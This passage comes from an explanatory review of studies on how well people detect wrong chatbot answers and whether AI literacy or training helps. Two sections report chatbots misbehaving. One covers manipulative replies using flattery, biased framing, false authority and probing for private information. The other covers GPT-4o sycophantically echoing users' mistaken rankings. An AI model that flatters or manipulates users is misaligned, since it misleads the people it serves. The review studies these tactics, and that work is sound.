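The columns for solved puzzles cover every puzzle, and the last two columns cover only puzzles on which people opened the chatbot. In the first experiment, people solved 45.8% of puzzles alone and 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong, so they lost about 31% of the correct answers they would have given alone. That 31% is a better estimate of the harm across the whole group than 80%. The harm was greater for people who relied on the chatbot often. Among participants without rewards in the third experiment, those who used it at least twice solved 26.8% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, compared with 41.9% for those who used it once or never.

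Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and it did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people to rate their confidence after every puzzle. People were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

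### Did rewards and feedback help?

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong AI answers about twice as often as the others and rejected right ones less often. Based on the group averages, they were much better at telling wrong answers from right ones (d′ of about 1.2, against 0.3 for the others) and only slightly more inclined to reject answers (c of about 0.8, against 1.0).

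However, the people given rewards and feedback were also much better at the puzzles. Everyone in this experiment did one puzzle without the chatbot, and 64.2% of those with rewards and feedback solved it, compared with 42.4% of those without. When the chatbot was wrong, the share of correct answers was proportionally 29% lower than this in the first group and 28% lower in the second. So the rewards and feedback probably helped mainly by getting people to work the puzzles out, which let them see that the chatbot was wrong. There is little sign that the rewards and feedback made people keep a larger share of their correct answers.

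Participants got both the money and the feedback or neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Money alone may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when people had an incentive to be accurate.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered the share they solved without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, but there was no reliable evidence that it changed how well they could tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

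### Ability, enjoyment and trust

After the puzzles, participants took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence and filled in questionnaires on need for cognition and trust in AI. Shaw and Nave calculated how each score changed the odds that someone would follow a wrong answer instead of rejecting it and solving the puzzle. Across the experiments, participants followed a wrong answer about 3.7 times for every time they rejected one and solved the puzzle.

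| One standard deviation higher on | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Approximate cases of following per successful rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.37 (0.26–0.51) | 1.4 |
| Need for cognition | 0.46 (0.33–0.64) | 1.7 |
| Trust in AI | 4.36 (2.95–6.46) | 16 |

The last column is a rough conversion that probably exaggerates the differences, but the effects are large. Trust in AI mattered at least as much as ability. Similarly, in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when a chatbot's first answer was wrong.

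The evidence for need for cognition is less consistent than the table suggests. In the first experiment, people who scored high on it opened the chatbot less often and solved more of the puzzles it got wrong. Once they had opened it, however, they were not clearly less likely to follow its wrong answers (odds ratio 0.74, 95% interval 0.36 to 1.51). Much of their advantage may therefore have come from using the chatbot less often.

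Research on related tasks also favours reasoning ability over enjoyment of thinking. In *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024) found that when misinformation people had read in the news was corrected, attitude change was associated with their fluid intelligence but not with how much they enjoy thinking. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites work by Chein and colleagues in which fluid intelligence was the only trait strongly associated with recognising AI-written text. However, a person can recognise such text without noticing that it is wrong.

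*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found a result in the opposite direction. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider views that conflict with one's own, had lower odds of correctly judging whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors (odds ratio 0.72). One possible reason is that open-minded readers are more willing to accept a doubtful plan.

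The Wharton results are hard to apply to unfamiliar subjects mainly because the puzzles test reasoning. Someone with high fluid intelligence who rejects "10 cents" has probably worked out that the ball costs 5 cents, much as the engineering students could work out their physics problems. Cognitive reflection also can't be a separate predictor in these experiments, because the task itself measures it. The experiments show that reasoning ability protects people when they could have found the answer themselves, but nobody can work out by reasoning alone what a patient with pancreatic cancer should eat.

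### A contradiction and a wrong figure

Suppose a history teacher in England asks a chatbot how long she has to sue a builder for breach of contract over a roof he finished badly in March 2021. The chatbot replies that she has six years from the breach, so she must start her claim by March 2025. She could catch this error without knowing any law, since six years from March 2021 is March 2027. She couldn't tell whether the period or the date was wrong, but she would know to look it up.

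Now suppose the chatbot replies that the homeowner has four years from the breach, so she must start her claim by March 2025. This time the arithmetic is right, and a careful reader would find no mistake. The figure sounds familiar because four years is the usual limit for claims over the sale of goods in the United States. A solicitor would know at once that the limit for an ordinary contract in England is six years, but anyone else would have to check. If the homeowner read this reply in late 2026, she might give up a claim that she could still bring.

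Few researchers have compared how easily people notice different kinds of false detail. In the brain-recording study *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 people recognised about 91% of false relations between things, 89% of false names and other entities, and 86% of false attributes, the category closest to a wrong number. The differences were not statistically significant.

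### How schooling could help

Education could help people catch errors by giving them background facts, a habit of checking, or skill at spotting contradictions. The Wharton experiments mostly concern the last of these. Checking that a 10-cent ball makes the total $1.20 is the same kind of step as checking that six years from 2021 is 2027. People with higher fluid intelligence rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but the experiments don't address whether schooling improves this skill.

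People may miss a contradiction within an answer if they don't compare its parts. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examines inconsistencies as one of the cues people use to judge an answer. In its small first study, ChatGPT's first response was wrong 13 times, and participants' final answers agreed with it in nine of those. Participants considered ChatGPT's explanations important for judging its reliability, so a smooth explanation may reassure them as much as an inconsistent one alerts them.

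The evidence that checking AI answers works is stronger than the evidence that educated people check more. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 American adults each rated the accuracy of nine AI answers, of which three were correct, three slightly wrong and three grossly wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves. Both groups with search results rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the first group did. Only the group that ran their own searches also rated the correct answers as more accurate. Because the researchers told them to search, the study doesn't show who would have done so on their own.

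Background facts probably protect people mainly against gross errors. Most adults know enough about the Sun to doubt that it is neon green, but not enough about English contract law to doubt a four-year limit on bringing a claim. People also sometimes fail to use facts they know, as the Moses illusion shows. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of users' own accounts, 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations. Of these, 58% said poor content quality was the main sign, while 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. These accounts describe only the errors people noticed, so they would not include a well-written error with a plausible figure that went unnoticed.

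### Evidence on schooling itself

None of these experiments gives an effect size for schooling alone. Shaw and Nave measured trust, fluid intelligence and thinking style but did not analyse education. Nahar, Lee and colleagues reported, in describing their sample, that 56% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Cantor and Marsh's experiment on the Moses illusion shows that subject knowledge adds something beyond schooling, but it does not measure the effect of schooling itself.

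The closest evidence comes from research on false news. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) cites a study by Guess and colleagues in which detection varied with age, education and media literacy. Readers can often judge a news story by its source and its politics, but these help little in checking a chatbot's paragraph about enzymes or contract law.

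A survey of a representative sample could show how many graduates and non-graduates use chatbots, say they check the answers, or think they have come across an error. It couldn't show how many errors each group misses, because respondents can't report errors they didn't notice. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said of hallucinations, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with overreliance. Its respondents did not feel strongly dependent on chatbots, although other studies it cites link frequent use to poorer performance.

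Researchers could learn more by adding a few AI answers, some of them wrong, to such a survey and asking respondents to judge them. This would give an error detection rate and a false alarm rate for each level of education. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference of five percentage points between graduates and non-graduates takes about 1,600 people in each group if each person judges one answer.

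Even then, a gap between the groups would not show that schooling caused it. People who stay in education longer may have reasoned better to begin with, and they tend to have different jobs and incomes. Younger adults are also more likely than older ones to have a degree and to use chatbots. Adding a short test of fluid intelligence to the survey would let researchers compare people who reason about equally well but left school at different ages. That comparison is closer to the question about the history teacher.

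## Whether AI literacy predicts error detection

The software developer is no better able than the history teacher to judge what a patient with pancreatic cancer should eat, but he does know that chatbots get some kinds of content wrong more often than others, such as references, exact figures and medical guidance. He can use this to predict where errors are likely, but not to determine whether a particular answer is wrong. *Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving* focuses on whether engineering students can recognise the limits of an answer and decide when to check it independently.

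### Where to spend ten checks

Suppose the developer gets 100 answers from a chatbot in a month and has time to check ten. Twenty answers cite published work, and 30% of these answers are wrong. The other 80 explain common Python functions, and 2.5% of these are wrong. The rates are only an illustration.

| | Answers | Wrong answers | Errors found by ten random checks | Errors found by checking ten references |
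|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 20 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Explanations | 80 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 8 | 0.8 | 3 |

The last two columns are averages. With ten random checks, he would cover about two references and eight explanations and find 0.8 errors. With ten checks of references, he would find 3, and he would need 37 or 38 random checks to find as many. He doesn't need to know the subject to gain this advantage, but he needs a reliable source and has to understand what he finds there. If he recognised only half of the errors in the references he checked, he would find 1.5.

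He would still miss five of the eight errors. Even if he checked all 20 references, he would miss the two wrong explanations, which an experienced Python programmer might notice while reading.

The advantage also depends on the developer being right about where chatbots fail. If he thought that explanations were most prone to error and checked ten of them, he would find 0.25 errors on average, fewer than by checking at random. Beliefs about AI go out of date, including those built into tests of AI literacy. According to *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), some questions in AI-LIT-H, a knowledge test, rely on assumptions that no longer hold. One is based on the assumption that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, and another on the assumption that humans understand irony better. Someone with an accurate picture of current systems could lose marks on these questions.

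Now suppose the developer has no time to check anything and rejects every reference. He flags 6 of the 8 wrong answers and 14 of the 92 right ones. This gives him a d′ of about 1.7, higher than Reader B's 1.28 in the earlier example. His whole d′ comes from knowing that references fail more often than explanations. He can't tell a right reference from a wrong one, or a right explanation from a wrong one.

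An experiment that uses only one type of answer would therefore miss this benefit of literacy. Blanchard and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed varied the type of content to see whether people examine some types more closely. They do cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which people got better at checking AI output for errors after reading descriptions of where the system tended to fail.

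### Self-ratings, tests and observed behaviour

A systematic review by Lintner, completed in mid-2024, found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which ask people to rate themselves. Two examples are the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), which includes people's confidence in their own abilities, and the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Questionnaire (AILQ), which covers feelings, behaviour, knowledge and ethics.

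People usually answer self-report AI literacy questionnaires by rating statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement in the 12-item Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale, as worded in *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education*, is "I can recognize the AI technology used in my educational applications and software". The questionnaire in *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool* includes "I critically evaluate the accuracy of generative AI-generated content". This second statement comes close to describing error detection, but a student who reads every answer carefully and still misses most of the errors could honestly choose "strongly agree".

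AI literacy tests use questions with right answers. The Generative AI Literacy Test (GLAT) has 20 multiple-choice questions, and its developers validated it with 355 students. AICOS, a test for adults, has 51 questions and a short version with 12. When 2,131 German-speaking adults took the short version, the median score was 8.

Even a good test may include few questions about errors. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has a question about which of four tasks based on a video game suits a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied. The right choice is brainstorming new character designs. A teacher who knows this understands something about chatbots, but it won't help her much in deciding which sentence of a reply to doubt.

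Researchers can also measure AI literacy by observing what people do. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had participants write an instruction for an AI assistant in a fictional scenario. A panel of language models scored each instruction out of 4, and its scores correlated at 0.83 with human scores. The researchers chose this task over asking people how often they used AI, partly because earlier work had found that use does not directly predict literacy. However, the task tests how well people write requests, which is a different skill from judging the replies.

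*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of 24 publications, argues that knowledge of AI, checking its output and relying on it should be treated separately. A person may know a lot about AI and still rely on it badly, and another may check everything without knowing how a language model works. On this view, the developer's score on a knowledge test doesn't show whether he will open a second source.

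### How well do self-ratings match test scores?

In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a self-rating questionnaire and a test. Both were built on the same framework, covering concepts, use, evaluation and ethics, so differences in subject matter would be less likely to explain a mismatch. After the researchers removed weak items, 13 self-rating statements and 18 test questions remained. They grouped the statements into four scores and the questions into three, then calculated all 12 correlations between the self-rating scores and the test scores.

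The correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The pair closest to error detection, teachers' ratings of their own ability to evaluate AI and their test scores on evaluating what AI can do, correlated at only 0.10. Short tests are imprecise, which pulls correlations towards zero, but a rough correction for this raises the highest correlation only to about 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues used a statistical method to group teachers with similar profiles. They found 43 who rated their AI literacy high but scored lower, and 59 who rated it low but scored near the average. A researcher who relied on self-ratings to identify the literate teachers would include the 43 and miss the 59.

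Verí combined three studies that compared MAILS with a test in the same people. The correlations were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The combined estimate was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.16, so there may be no relationship. All three studies come from one research programme, and Verí points out that the correlation and p-value reported in the largest are inconsistent with each other. AICOS correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test, much more strongly than with people's ratings of themselves.

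In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (Hosseini, 2026), 13 students in an online database course answered six self-rating questions adapted from MAILS and AILQ and five multiple-choice questions on topics such as prompts and fine-tuning. Students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower on the multiple-choice questions (r = −0.39, p ≈ 0.21). Hosseini suggests that this could be a sign of overestimation. With so few students, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.2, so the result is inconclusive and adds little to the larger studies.

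Self-ratings are still useful for measuring confidence, which affects how people use AI. But a study that finds no link between self-rated literacy and catching errors provides almost no evidence about whether knowledge of AI helps.

### Literacy and what people do with AI answers

Tested AI literacy seems to predict how well people work with AI. Verí describes an experiment by Jin and colleagues, the developers of GLAT, in which 83 people took the test, rated their own skill with ChatGPT and did tasks using generative AI. Test scores predicted their performance better than self-ratings. This is good evidence for the test, but people can do well on such tasks by asking better questions, without catching any wrong answers.

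The study closest to error detection had people rate their own habits rather than testing their knowledge. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item scale of how far people verify AI output, want to understand it and reflect on their use of it. They then had people judge claims in a fact-checking task that ran on a GPT model. People who scored higher checked more and judged more accurately. The scale explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.24.

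The effect is modest but believable, and the researchers observed people's judgements instead of asking about them. The result doesn't show whether sensitivity or response bias changed, since accuracy combines the two. Participants could also answer "unsure", and those with higher scores did so slightly less often, which may explain part of their advantage. The result also doesn't show that knowing how language models fail helped, because a careful person would probably check claims from any source.

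Questionnaire studies can find larger correlations, but this evidence is weaker. In *The perceived impact of artificial intelligence on academic learning*, students who reported more structured conversations with ChatGPT on familiar topics also reported verifying its output more (r = 0.38, 84 students). Both measures are self-reported, so people who like to see themselves as careful will score high on both.

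Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, tried to separate AI literacy from domain knowledge. They asked 85 people to play a homeowner who wants to cut the electricity bill. Participants talked for as long as they liked to GPT-4o, which had the home's energy data, and then named the five most promising changes in behaviour. The researchers divided them into four groups by high or low knowledge of home energy use and high or low AI literacy, and compared the groups on 20 measures, such as prompt length.

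Only one measure, the share of the five appliances on the researchers' reference list that a participant identified, differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037). The difference came from AI literacy, not domain knowledge. However, if there were no real differences and the 20 tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. A common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0025.

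The result is weak evidence for other reasons too. Jung and colleagues measured both literacy and domain knowledge by self-rating, and the literacy score depended partly on how often and how long people used AI tools, so it partly measures habit. The reference list is also debatable, because it includes the dishwasher but not the washing machine, although the researchers' own analysis rated the washing machine's potential for savings as moderate and the dishwasher's as low to moderate. And the study did not measure error detection, since a participant could match the list by accepting whatever GPT-4o proposed.

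Jung and colleagues suggest that language models may even out differences in expertise. But the study had about 21 people per group, so its 19 non-significant results could equally mean that it was too small to find the differences.

Some chatbot replies mislead without stating anything false. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, had 34 people compare manipulative and neutral replies in eleven scenarios. The manipulative tactics included exaggerated agreement, biased framing and attempts to draw out private information. Participants easily noticed replies that broke strong social norms, such as a chatbot pretending to have authority, and replies that seemed to have a commercial motive. They often missed flattery and wordiness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgement.

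Participants' self-rated AI literacy showed no clear relationship with what they recognised. But a study of 34 people can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.46 or more, nearly twice the 0.24 in the fact-checking task. Noticing manipulation is also a different skill from noticing a factual error, since a person can see that a chatbot is flattering her without knowing the subject. Experience with chatbots might even make manipulation harder to notice, because someone who has read thousands of flattering replies may stop finding them unusual.

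*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study of 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them in computer science and engineering. Each student watched seven short videos of everyday actions and answered a question about the order of events, such as what happened after a person held a blanket. They then saw a response they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had put errors into the responses for 13 students. Another 27 saw correct reference answers, and the other 16 saw unaltered responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

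After each response, the students chose how they would use the AI for a similar task in future. They chose to use it and check its output in 58.7% of cases, to reject its help in 29.1% and to delegate fully in 12.2%. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about one sixth as large for students who saw planted errors (odds ratio 0.17, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.63), which suggests that these students noticed at least some of the errors.

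But these students had watched the videos and answered the questions themselves, so they could see an error without knowing anything about AI. People with no technical training might have reacted the same way, and the study had no such group for comparison. Chiatti and colleagues recorded students' preferences about future tasks, not whether they flagged the response in front of them. This measure might not distinguish students who became wary of every response from those who doubted only the wrong ones. The researchers also started planting errors partway through the study and didn't assign students to conditions by simple random allocation, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

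With each further task, the students' odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by 22%, which would roughly triple them between the first task and the seventh. Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and the increase could reflect tiredness or practice. If it holds up, even people who know a lot about AI may become willing to hand over more control within 15 minutes.

### People who know less about AI are keener to use it

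Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in cross-country data and six further studies that people with lower AI literacy tended to be more receptive to AI. Their four surveys found that people expect the opposite. Literacy here means actual knowledge of AI. Receptivity means interest in having AI complete tasks, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary of the paper, *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI This Study Finds*.

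Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require human qualities. This may explain the link between literacy and receptivity to AI, which depended on whether people thought of a task as distinctively human. Writing a poem is plausibly such a task, and someone who knows that a language model produces text by predicting what comes next may find the poem less astonishing. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or in how much they feared its impact on humanity, did not explain the link.

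Receptivity is a person's interest in giving AI a task, while detection is recognising when its answer is wrong. Someone who dislikes chatbots and rejects everything they write has low receptivity but does not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. An enthusiastic radiologist may use AI on every scan and still overrule it when it flags a harmless loop in a blood vessel.

So AI-literate people could be less receptive to AI and no better at catching its errors. Suppose two people each reject 40% of the wrong answers they get from a chatbot that is wrong 8% of the time. One asks it 100 questions and accepts 4.8 wrong answers on average. The other, who knows more about AI and is less impressed by it, asks 50 and accepts 2.4. The second person accepts half as many errors without being any better at spotting them, but also misses the correct answers the chatbot would have given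 to the other 50 questions.

AI-literate people could also be both less receptive to AI and better at catching its errors. Someone who knows that chatbots invent references may avoid asking for them and check any that a chatbot gives anyway. Tully and colleagues' finding is consistent with AI-literate people being better at catching errors, but also with their being no better.

Lower receptivity might still affect how people read answers. If awe makes people less inclined to question a reply, those who know more should question more replies, both right and wrong. Research by Klein-Avraham and colleagues, which Verí reviews, gives this some support. Among the 800 adults they tested in Israel, those who knew more about how to interpret AI-generated information trusted generative AI less. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its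 wrong answers. But none of these studies tested the full link from knowledge through lower trust to fewer accepted errors in the same people. An indirect link like this is also weaker than either of its steps. If knowledge correlated at −0.3 with trust, and trust at 0.3 with following wrong answers, this route alone would give a correlation of only about −0.09 between knowledge and following wrong answers.

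### Sensitivity, response bias or neither?

None of these studies tested people's AI literacy and also calculated their sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). The indirect evidence is somewhat better for response bias, since people who know more about AI tend to trust it less and be less eager to use it. The evidence for sensitivity is the fact-checking result, which concerns checking habits and may partly reflect bias. Literacy probably makes people a little more suspicious, but it is unclear whether it also makes them better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

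An experiment to test whether AI literacy predicts error detection would need a literacy test, a test of subject knowledge, and at least two types of AI answer that fail at different rates. Only some participants would be able to look things up. Literacy could help in three ways, and each would produce a different pattern of results.

| If more literate people... | Wrong answers they flag | Right answers they flag | Where the effect would appear |
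|---|---|---|---|
| are more suspicious in general | More | More | In c, for every type of answer |
| know which types fail more often | More in error-prone types, fewer in others | More in error-prone types, fewer in others | In d′ across all answers, but not within one type |
| check more, or check better | More | The same or fewer | In d′ within each type, but only when they can look things up |

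Researchers would need about 200 people to detect a correlation of 0.2 between literacy and d′, and nearly 800 to detect a correlation of 0.1. Each person would also have to judge many answers. With 20 wrong and 20 right ones, Reader B's measured d′ would typically be off by about 0.5, and noise of that size hides weak correlations.

The test would have to use errors the system itself made. Knowing that chatbots often invent references helps only if the wrong answers include invented references about as often as a chatbot would produce them. If researchers planted errors evenly across all types of answer, a person who knew where the system tends to fail would gain nothing from that knowledge, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that it is useless.

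## Whether training in how AI fails helps people catch errors

People who know more about AI may catch more of its errors for reasons other than that knowledge. For example, careful people may both read about AI and check its answers. Researchers can get around this problem by giving a lesson to some people and not to others. A good lesson would lead people to accept a smaller share of wrong answers without rejecting a much larger share of right ones.

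### A four-minute lesson

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, described its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave advice on using it wisely. The 19 students who received it spent 4.3 minutes reading on average. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths, which took them 0.9 minutes on average.

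Everyone then worked through eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer. GPT-4o had made the errors itself, but the researchers chose the puzzles so that four answers were right and four were wrong. Students first decided whether to use the answer. If they declined, they picked one of four other options.

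| | Lesson (19 students) | No lesson (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The fall in wrong answers accepted was not statistically significant, but the rise in right answers rejected was (p = 0.025). From the group averages, d′ (how well students told right answers from wrong ones) was about 0.7 without the lesson and 0.4 with it, and c (their reluctance to reject answers) was about 0.5 and 0.15. So the lesson seems to have made students readier to reject answers, with no sign that it made them better at choosing which ones. At these rates, with an AI that is right 80% of the time, students who had the lesson would catch one or two more errors in every 100 answers and reject 14 more correct answers.

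The lesson may simply have put students off ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because a general aversion should also have lowered the share of wrong answers students accepted. But that share did fall, by seven points, and in a sample this small a general aversion could easily produce a significant change in one measure but not the other. The 95% interval for the effect on wrong answers accepted, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The researchers would have needed about 260 students in each group to detect a seven-point fall reliably.

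Excluding students may also have affected the result. The researchers dropped five people who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, and they mention no such rule for the control text. Students who skim a lesson probably also accept ChatGPT's answers without checking them, so removing them from one group only would make that group look more sceptical. If all five had accepted every answer and been counted, the lesson group would have accepted about 59% of the wrong answers and rejected about 29% of the right ones. The lesson would then have appeared not to help students reject wrong answers, and to do less harm to their acceptance of right ones.

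To catch some of GPT-4o's errors, students needed to read the working but didn't need a lesson about language models. In one answer, GPT-4o gave the weight of an object on a scale as −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted the answer. In another, its result implied that 26 and 22 are divisible by five, and 21 students accepted it.

Students who rejected a wrong answer often didn't know the right one. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the correct option 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On two puzzles, only 3 of 35 rejections led to the correct option. Many of these students probably doubted the answer without finding the mistake. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so extra time had much the same effect as the lesson.

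Earlier experiments had better results. According to Puppart and Aru, Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice after a short warning that the AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found that reminders to verify a language model's answers reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. Four minutes may also be too short to change how students who have used ChatGPT for two years see it.

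Peters and Scharlau ran two image-classification experiments in which the quality of the AI's advice fell as the task went on. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary by TRR 318, the German research centre where they work.

### A two-hour workshop in a French school

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. The pupils discussed common problems in chatbot answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary. The examples came from outside science.

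Two days later the pupils solved six science problems in 90 minutes with help from a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. A control group that had not attended the workshop did the same problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
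|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The trained pupils rejected more poor prompts without rejecting many more good ones, but the evidence that they could tell the two apart better is weak. Average d′ was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act when they noticed a problem, for example by asking another question. Trained pupils asked follow-up questions about twice as often, and those who did got better final answers, which supports this explanation.

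Needless rejections also did less harm to the trained pupils' scores. In the control group, pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own scored about four points lower on that problem than when they accepted one. The trained pupils scored no lower when they rewrote good prompts, which suggests that a needless rejection does little harm if the person knows what to do next.

Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The trained pupils' verdicts differed more between good and poor prompts, and Clerc and colleagues take this as a sign of more accurate judgement. But they did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they could not check whether any particular answer was right or directly count the wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. They used the quality of the prompt as a stand-in, after confirming that poor prompts usually got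 poor answers. They also made this comparison only where pupils had accepted the prompt, and the two groups accepted prompts at different rates.

The assignment to groups is a bigger weakness. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so one group may have had better science pupils or a more demanding teacher. The two groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but the researchers did not measure their ability in science. The analysis accounts for each pupil solving several problems but not for similarities between classmates, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

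Many pupils also dropped out. Of the 162 who took part at first, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, about a quarter of those who had attended, and another 19 did not finish all six problems. If absent pupils tend to be less diligent, their absence left the trained group more diligent than it was at the start, which could explain some of its advantage. The gap on the follow-up questions is harder to explain this way because it was so large, but the one-point gap in final scores could easily have come from dropouts or from differences between the classes.

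### Training people to ask differently

Part of what the French pupils learned was how to ask the AI questions. Better questions can reduce the number of errors a person sees, even if she gets no better at spotting the ones that remain.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied errors that come from the user. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The researchers asked 60 adults, with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots, to rank items by their usefulness for survival in imagined emergencies. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and gave a final ranking. They did this for two emergencies before the training and two after it.

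On average, 2.2 of the items in a participant's own top six were not in the experts' top six. For each extra wrong item a participant started with, GPT-4o's recommendations contained about 0.26 more wrong items. The final ranking was worse when the advice repeated more of a participant's mistakes. GPT-4o may not have been deferring to people in every case, because people and language models could share popular misconceptions about survival, and a model may also reuse what is already in the conversation.

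All 60 participants watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. The control group of 28 then watched a second video with general tips for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about how AI agrees with users and five techniques for dealing with it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. Afterwards, GPT-4o was less likely to put the trained group's wrong items in the same positions as they had (odds ratio 0.26, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it repeated as many of their wrong items as before, relative to the control group, and their final rankings did not improve.

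The fall in exact copying may be partly regression to the mean. Before the training, GPT-4o's order for the wrong items had already matched this group's order more closely than the control group's, so this group's copying had more room to fall. Both groups had a lesson in AI literacy, so the experiment doesn't show how either lesson compares with no training, although neither group's final rankings improved detectably after the videos.

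Another approach is to teach people which questions not to ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues recruited about 600 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Those shown a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions said they were less likely to ask it higher-risk questions than a control group did (about 2.4 with the animation and 2.7 with the images, against 3.1, on a five-point scale). Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change.

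The participants responded more selectively than the Estonian students, becoming more cautious only where a mistake could do more harm. But they were stating what they would do in invented scenarios. Someone worried about a lump late at night may still ask an AI, and the trial doesn't show whether the lesson would help her judge the reply.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

There is some reason to expect training to help doctors. Puppart and Aru cite work by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI favoured than those who called themselves extremely familiar. But the clinicians rated their own familiarity, and agreeing with the AI isn't necessarily a mistake.

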